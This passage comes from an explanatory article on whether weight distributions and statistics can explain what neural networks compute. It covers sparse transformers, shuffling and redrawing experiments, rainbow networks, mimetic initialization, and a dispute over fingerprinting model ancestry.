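They also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights over a billion tokens. About 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. Many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the helpful effects in the sample totaled 13 times the harmful ones. If the effects of removing virtual weights were additive, keeping about 2.4% of them would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%.

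Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is not enough to make this model simple, and that a better choice of features might help more. The results come from a single small model whose loss was still falling when training ended. They do not imply that 70% of the stored weights are unnecessary, because each virtual weight combines many stored weights and each stored weight contributes to many virtual ones. Removing a virtual weight therefore does not correspond to deleting any particular stored weight.

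### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can force a model to use only a few connections from the start, instead of searching for the important ones after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The team also kept only about a quarter of the activation values at each point where the model reads or writes.

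The training method applies magnitude pruning after every update, keeping the largest weights in each matrix and setting the rest to zero. The number of weights it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Deleting small weights all at once from a finished model destroys it at much lower sparsity, but here the other weights can adapt throughout training.

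To measure how simple the models' computations were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other components that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its components. At equal loss on ordinary text, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.

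The quotation-mark circuit needs nine connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates which kind it is. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so the circuit uses about a fifth of them.

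Another circuit determines how many brackets the model uses to close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

In models of the same total size, forcing more weights to zero made circuits simpler but text prediction worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect this approach to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

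The kurtosis of the residual stream activations also rose as the weights became sparser, which suggests that the model was using fewer coordinates to represent each feature.

### From sparse models to dense ones

If a sparse model can do a task, then the task has a solution with few connections. A dense model trained without a sparsity constraint may spread the computation over many more weights, and the 16-fold difference in circuit size suggests that dense models often do.

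Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. Besides making the same mistake with long lists, they tend to predict the same tokens well or poorly. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The two examples were hand-picked, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

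According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the sparse training in 2026 and found that some of the resulting small circuits were easy to interpret but did not faithfully describe what the model computed. If a small circuit can misrepresent the sparse model it came from, we need separate evidence before applying it to a dense model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compared sparse and dense models one weight at a time. They deleted a single feed-forward weight, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. They counted a rule as good if it applied to no more than half of the text, and if restoring the weight recovered at least 75% of its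 effect in the first test and at most 25% in the second.

| Model | Good rule on the original text | Good rule across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights tested. The second column is more trustworthy, because a rule can fit accidental patterns in the text it was derived from. Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they make the fairest comparison.

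The models also differed in how much individual weights mattered. In the sparse models, a fair number of weights changed the loss by at least 0.0001 when deleted. Very few did in Drori's dense model, and none did in the Pythia sample. Super weights are a rare exception in some larger dense models.

An effect too small to notice in one weight can be large across a model. Pythia-70M has about 12.6 million feed-forward weights. If deleting each one raised the loss by a millionth, the effects would sum to 12.6. By comparison, a model with the same vocabulary that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. The effects of real deletions do not simply add up like this, but the calculation shows why testing weights one at a time cannot establish that they are unused. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's low percentages for dense models are what one would expect if performance depended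 mostly on many weights acting together.

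## Can a distribution explain what a network computes?

A distribution of individual weights cannot explain what a network computes, because two networks can contain the same weights in different places and compute different functions. The distribution can still help predict a model's performance and rule out some theories of how it trained. The best evidence for a statistical explanation comes from image classifiers that kept most of their accuracy after researchers replaced their weights with random draws from distributions. But those distributions also included how weights vary together, which a histogram leaves out.

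### Prediction, constraint and explanation

Researchers make three kinds of claims about weight statistics, and each needs different evidence. One is that a statistic predicts a property of a model, which is true if knowing the statistic improves guesses about the property. Prediction doesn't require a causal connection, so the correlation between spectra and model quality could be real even if the theory used to explain it is wrong.

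A statistic can test a theory if some of the statistic's possible values would contradict the theory. For example, Ding found that most of Pythia's matrices changed by more than their initial norm, which rules out the idea that training changed them only slightly. Several other theories are compatible with the same measurement.

An explanation should let someone predict how the model will treat a new input, or what will change if they edit a particular part. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit meets this standard, because they used it to predict a mistake on long lists before they observed it.

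The shape of a histogram is weak evidence for or against the idea that a language model is a collection of many small independent heuristics. One reader of Conjecture's GPT-2 survey argued that such a model's histograms should be close to Gaussian, so the heavy tails in the survey were evidence against the idea. But independent heuristics of unequal strength could also produce heavy tails, and a highly coordinated matrix can have Gaussian entries.

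### Copying and swapping

The main argument against explaining a computation by its statistics needs only two small matrices:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $C$ and $S$ both contain two ones and two zeros, and both have singular values 1 and 1. But $C$ copies the input (3, 5), while $S$ turns it into (5, 3), so even the histogram and the spectrum together cannot distinguish copying from swapping. With ten coordinates, 3,628,800 different matrices reorder the input, and all have the same histogram of entries and the same singular values.

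Some rearrangements make no difference, though. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block with nonlinear function $g$, then

$$g(xW_{\mathrm{in}}P)\,P^\top W_{\mathrm{out}}=g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}} .$$

Relabelling the neurons between two matrices the same way in both leaves the function unchanged. A block with $C$ as both of its matrices therefore computes the same function as a block with $S$ as both, because the second swap undoes the first. A block with $S$ followed by $C$ computes a different function, because the function depends on how the arrangement of one matrix fits that of the next.

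Relabelling the hidden neurons accounts for only a small share of the possible rearrangements of the weights. In a block with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and eight different weights, there are 576 ways to rearrange the entries within the two matrices, and only two of them come from relabelling the hidden neurons.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of Gaussian weights in bfloat16 holds about 10.5 bits of information per weight, or 176 million bits in total. Its exact histogram lists counts for at most 65,536 possible values, which takes no more than about 1.6 million bits. Over 99% of the information is in how the weights are arranged. Only about 43,000 bits of that come from the order of the 4,096 hidden neurons, which doesn't affect what the network computes. The model may not need all the rest, since some models work well with their weights rounded to four bits, but the part it needs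 can't be identified from the histogram.

### Shuffling weights in small networks

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested whether a distribution can summarize what a network learns early in training. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten categories. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of its weights, returned the others to values saved early in training, and trained again.

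Pruned networks with only 16.8% of the weights could match the original network when the saved values came from step 500, but they did worse when the values came from the random initialization. The first 500 steps had therefore changed the weights in some useful way. To test whether the new distribution was responsible, the researchers shuffled the saved weights before training the pruned networks.

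After the weights were shuffled across the whole network or within each layer, the pruned networks did no better than they had from the original initialization. The same was true for weights saved at step 2,000. Shuffling only among weights of the same sign preserved some of the benefit, especially at step 2,000, so part of the useful arrangement was in the signs.

A shuffle is also a large change. If a layer's weights are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, shuffling them changes each one by about $1.4\sigma$. Across all their experiments, Frankle and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower after larger changes (the correlation was −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000). The size of the change therefore accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy, and random noise might have done much of the same damage. The drop in accuracy still shows that more than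 the histogram matters, because a shuffle leaves the histogram unchanged however much it changes individual weights.

These experiments measured how well a network could learn after the shuffle, not whether a trained network still worked. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested trained digit classifiers, which still worked when a middle layer was reset to its own starting values but not when it was given new values from the same distribution. Both replacements had the same statistics, but the rest of the network had trained alongside only the original starting values.

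A calculation in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) shows how this dependence can arise. It concerns recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves. Suppose such a network is linear, with an input vector $m$, an output vector $w$ and a recurrent matrix $W_0+W_1$, where $W_0$ is random and $W_1$ is learned. If $B=(I-W_0)^{-1}$, the output is $w^\top(I-W_0-W_1)^{-1}m$, and a learned change of strength $a$ toward the target output $\hat z$ has the form

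$$W_1=a\,\hat z\,(B^\top w)(Bm)^\top .$$

The learned part thus contains a copy of the random part's effect on $w$ and $m$. When $W_1$ is small, it adds about $a\beta^2\hat z$ to the output, where $\beta$ is the average of $w^\top BB^\top w$. The network reaches its target when $a=1/\beta^2$.

If we shuffle $W_0$ but leave $W_1$ alone, the random part keeps the same statistics but no longer matches the copy inside $W_1$. Both factors of $\beta$ then drop to 1, and the output falls to $\hat z/\beta^2$. For a network with $N$ neurons and random weights with standard deviation $0.8/\sqrt N$, $\beta$ is about 2.8, so the shuffle leaves about 13% of the target output. The original random values carried no information about the task, but the trained network depended on them.

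### Redrawing a transformer's weights

After Conjecture published its Pythia study, a reader proposed testing whether the distributions it had found mattered by training a model from new starting weights, either sampled from the trained histogram or made by shuffling a finished model's weights. Much faster training would show that the usual Gaussian initialization is poor. If the speed stayed the same, the trained distribution would probably be a side effect of learning. One of the study's researchers expected a modest gain only in the earliest steps, and knew of nobody who had run the experiment.

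No one appears to have published this test on Pythia, but two earlier studies tried something close to it. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took a trained GPT-2 and froze its attention and feed-forward weights. They trained only the input and output layers, the position embeddings and the normalization parameters, on seven tasks that did not involve ordinary text. They then repeated this with random weights that matched the mean and standard deviation of the trained weights in each layer. The table compares the resulting accuracies with those from GPT-2's default initialization.

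| Task | Trained weights | Redrawn from mean and standard deviation | Default random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling strings of bits | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Comparing two strings of bits (XOR) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps (nested list operations) | 38.4% | 37.4% | 34.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 68.2% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time | 38.6% | 33.1% | 36.1% |
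| Protein folds | 12.7% | 11.0% | 9.3% |

The redrawn weights recovered 87% of the gap between default and trained weights on MNIST and 76% on ListOps, but they did worse than the default on both versions of CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues concluded that better starting statistics alone could not replace pretraining. The gains on MNIST and ListOps show that a random transformer with suitable scales can pass on its input in a form that a trained output layer can use, but they are not evidence that the redrawn network kept anything GPT-2 had learned about language.

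Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, pretrained T5-Small, a language model with 60 million weights, on artificial tasks. In one, called Set, the model had to copy a sequence of tokens but leave out repeats. The researchers then drew the weights in each matrix of a new model from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the corresponding pretrained matrix, and fine-tuned all of the new model's weights on practical tasks.

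The next table gives results for two of the six tasks. The first score measures how many words a generated summary shares with a reference summary. The second is the percentage of requests that the model converted exactly into a formal command.

| Starting weights | Summarization | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Default random weights | 18.9 | 38.6 |
| Default, with gains before attention scaled as in the Set model | 25.1 | 58.9 |
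| One overall scale taken from the Set model | 26.1 | 38.7 |
| Mean and standard deviation of each matrix in the Set model | 29.8 | 66.6 |
| All weights of the Set model | 32.8 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary pretraining on text | 35.8 | 81.0 |

Averaged over the six tasks, the statistics of each matrix provided 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. Wu and colleagues say that one scale for the whole model gives almost no improvement, which is true for the commands in this table but not for summarization. The means were unnecessary for the ordinary matrices, since drawing them with mean zero and the pretrained standard deviations worked about as well.

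Much of the effect came from the normalization gains before attention. Pretraining on the artificial tasks reduced their averages from 1 to below 0.4 in most layers. Setting all of these gains to 0.2 and leaving everything else at its default raised the summarization score to 28.2 and the command score to 56.4.

A likely reason is that the gain multiplies both the queries and the keys in self-attention. A gain of 0.2 therefore shrinks the attention scores 25-fold, which spreads attention more evenly at the start of fine-tuning. That could make the model easier to train without giving it any knowledge of language.

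Both studies matched means and standard deviations rather than the detailed shape of the histogram. They show that the width of each matrix's distribution matters for learning, but they did not test whether heavy tails help.

### Rainbow networks

The strongest evidence that a distribution can explain what a network computes is in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023). Guth, Ménard and colleagues replaced all the learned weights in an image classifier's hidden layers with random ones and recovered most of its accuracy without retraining those layers.

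Their method treats each neuron's incoming weights as one vector $w_i$ drawn from a distribution shared by the whole layer. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, the covariance matrix describes it completely:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_iw_i^\top ,$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons. The entries of $C$ record which weights tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and each neuron's two weights have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The histogram is the same as it would be without the correlation, but the layer now responds much more strongly to the sum of its inputs than to their difference.

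To build a new network, the researchers first estimate this matrix for every layer of a trained network. They then draw the new first layer at random from the distribution estimated for that layer. Each new neuron differs from the old ones, so the second layer cannot yet use them correctly.

However, if the layer is wide, its activations are nearly a rotated version of the originals. To find the rotation, they run the training images through both networks and choose the $A$ that minimizes

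$$E_x\left[\lVert A\,\hat\phi(x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\phi(x)$ and $\hat\phi(x)$ are the old and new activations for image $x$. They then rotate the second layer's covariance to match, using $A^\top CA$, and draw that layer. Repeating this for each layer gives a complete network. At the end they either rotate the old classifier to fit the new activations or train a new one.

Guth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with scattering networks that had seven hidden layers. These networks use fixed filters to detect spatial patterns and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. At the largest width, the trained network reached 92% accuracy, while the redrawn network reached 85% with the rotated classifier and 89% with a retrained one. The drop in accuracy was larger for narrower networks.

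Most comparable methods without learned features score below 83%, which suggests that the covariances contained much of what the network had learned. But the comparison is not decisive, because the paper also cites an untrained method based on a different architecture that reached 90%.

#### How much does a covariance contain?

A covariance matrix contains far more information than a histogram. For a layer with 512 inputs, it has 131,328 independent entries, about half the number of weights in a 512 × 512 matrix. It simplifies the description of the layer only if a few directions matter. In a smaller scattering network with 128 neurons per layer, about 30 directions captured nearly all the useful information in the layer examined.

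The covariances alone aren't sufficient either. The copying matrix $C$ and the swapping matrix $S$ have the same covariance. The rainbow method can replace one with the other only because it then rotates the next layer to compensate. This extends the freedom to relabel neurons, because in a sufficiently wide network of this kind the next layer can approximately compensate for a rotation as well as a reordering.

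#### Would it work for a language model?

Guth and colleagues did not test language models, and their results on harder image tasks are a reason for caution. On ImageNet, which has many more categories than CIFAR-10, the Gaussian version was inadequate at practical widths. They also expect it to fail for ordinary convolutional networks, because a single Gaussian cannot produce the spatial filters these networks learn, which are tuned to particular orientations and frequencies. They suggest trying mixtures of Gaussians instead.

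Their account of training also does not fit all of Pythia. In the scattering network, training mainly stretched the initial weights along a few directions and left the neurons in almost the same positions relative to one another. Pythia's attention output matrices have nearly random spectra, so if training had changed them in this way, it would have stretched them only mildly, and their final weights would still resemble the initial ones. But in Ding's measurements, the median cosine similarity between the final and initial weights was less than 0.1.

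Redrawing a language model's weights from a Gaussian with the same covariance can also lose individual weights that the model depends on. Llama-7B, for example, can't generate coherent text without one large weight, called its super weight. The Gaussian would spread that weight's variance over many neurons, so the redrawn network would lack this large connection.

### Mimetic initialization

Transformers learn some patterns that researchers can describe simply and build into new models. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) noticed two such patterns in pretrained models, especially vision transformers. The product of the query and key matrices resembled the identity matrix, and the product of the value and output matrices resembled the negative of the identity.

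New transformers that started with approximately these products and otherwise random values gained more than 5% in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than 4% on ImageNet. This required no pretraining, because the two patterns can be written as a formula.

The separate histograms don't show the query-key pattern. Suppose $W_Q$ is a random matrix with 64 columns whose entries have variance 1/64, and $W_K$ is identical to it. Both histograms are Gaussian, but the diagonal entries of $W_QW_K^\top$ are close to 1, while the others are typically about 0.125 in magnitude. Each token therefore tends to attend to tokens with similar residual vectors. Shuffling the entries of either matrix would remove the large diagonal values without changing the histograms.

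Unlike a rainbow network, a transformer with this initialization still has to learn its task. The method shows that a simple relation between matrices makes a good starting point. The relation also partly explains what an attention head does, which is to compare tokens by similarity, but it does not identify which similarities the trained head uses.

### Predicting accuracy from weight summaries

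Statistics can predict performance very well while explaining even less. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four datasets. They predicted accuracy from simple summaries of each layer's weights, such as means, variances and quantiles. The predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.98, meaning they accounted for over 98% of the variation in accuracy between networks.

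The networks were trained with many different settings, some of which worked badly. A summary of the weights can show that a network barely trained or that strong regularization shrank its weights, and both affect accuracy. The predictor can therefore estimate accuracy well from signs of how training went, without any information about how a network identifies a picture.

Such a prediction would fail if someone reordered the network's output neurons. In a digit classifier that is right 95% of the time, each output neuron's weights could be moved to the next digit, so that the output for 3 becomes the output for 4. Every answer that was correct would then be wrong, and accuracy would be at most 5%. The predictor would still predict 95%, because the summaries of every layer would be unchanged. Its success depends on the networks having been trained normally and not edited afterward.

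That limitation may not matter in practice if nobody tampers with the weights. But a predictor that works for small classifiers may not transfer to language models, because there are far fewer of them and they differ in size, data and architecture. Ding presents his Weibull measurements as a way to find matrices with unusual distributions, not to predict performance.

### Can standard deviations reveal a model's ancestry?

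Ye and colleagues had already proposed identifying model families by the standard deviations of their matrices. A similar method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) led to a public dispute. The paper calculated the standard deviations of the attention matrices in each layer and compared how they changed with depth. It argued that this pattern survives extensive further training and can therefore expose a model copied from another.

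HonestAGI, the group behind the claim, applied the method to Pangu Pro MoE, a language model from Huawei. It reported a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Qwen rather than training it from scratch. Huawei denied this, saying it had developed and trained the model independently.

The meaning of a 0.927 correlation depends on how similar unrelated models are. If the standard deviations in two independently trained models follow the same trend with depth, and this trend accounts for 90% of the variance between layers in each, the expected correlation is 0.9. Shared trends are plausible because many models have similar architectures and training recipes. In the smaller GPT-2 models, for instance, Conjecture found that the matrices that write to the residual stream have larger weights in later layers.

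A fair test would compare the reported correlation with those between many pairs of independently trained models of similar depth. The reported value would be strong evidence of copying if those correlations rarely exceeded 0.5, but weak evidence if they were often around 0.9. Any threshold should also come from models other than the ones under suspicion.

Comparing the individual weights would be a much more powerful test. Two unrelated matrices with a million entries typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.001. In Pythia, the median similarity between initial and final weights was at least 0.03, so a copied matrix could remain recognizable even after very long training. Someone could hide the resemblance by reordering neurons, so the test would first have to match the neurons of the two models. The test would also be harder if the new model had a different width.

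### A map, a macroscopic theory, or the wrong scale?

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability can gain from statistics. Conjecture held that basic statistics cannot explain a model's behaviour by themselves, but can narrow down what might be happening inside it and show where to look more closely.

For example, Ding used Weibull slopes to find the suppressed channels in Qwen, which nobody had been looking for. It is still unknown what those channels do, if anything.

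Nicolini and colleagues compare interpretability with statistical mechanics, which explains the large-scale properties of matter through the behaviour of its particles. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. On this view, a theory of weight distributions might explain a model's abilities without accounting for every weight.

The analogy works only if the parts are interchangeable. Swapping two identical molecules in a gas changes nothing, but swapping two weights in a network usually changes its function. Whole neurons are interchangeable, provided that each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. For a feed-forward block with $n$ neurons, incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weights $v$, the output can be written as an average over neurons:

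$$y(x)=n\,E_{(u,v)}\left[g(x\cdot u)\,v\right].$$

The joint distribution of $u$ and $v$ therefore determines exactly what the block computes. But the full distribution is a list of all the neurons in no particular order, so it is no simpler than the weights. It becomes a useful theory only if a much shorter description of it gives nearly the same output, as the covariances did for the scattering networks.

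The opposing view is that statistics are too coarse for interpretability, and that researchers should study particular neurons, features and circuits. Copying and swapping are good evidence that single-weight histograms are too coarse. But finer methods can also fail to isolate what a model learned in training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common scores for how understandable a model's features are can be similar whether or not the model has been trained. A feature that is easy to describe may reflect the input text or the architecture, so a random model is a useful control for feature studies as well as for histograms.

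One could test the macroscopic view on a language model by replacing the neurons of a single feed-forward block with random draws from a mixture of Gaussians fitted jointly to their incoming and outgoing weights. Any super weights would stay in place. If the loss barely changed with a mixture of ten or twenty groups, those groups would summarize what the block computes. If the loss recovered only with nearly as many groups as neurons, the block's function would depend on its individual neurons, and researchers would have to study them one by one.
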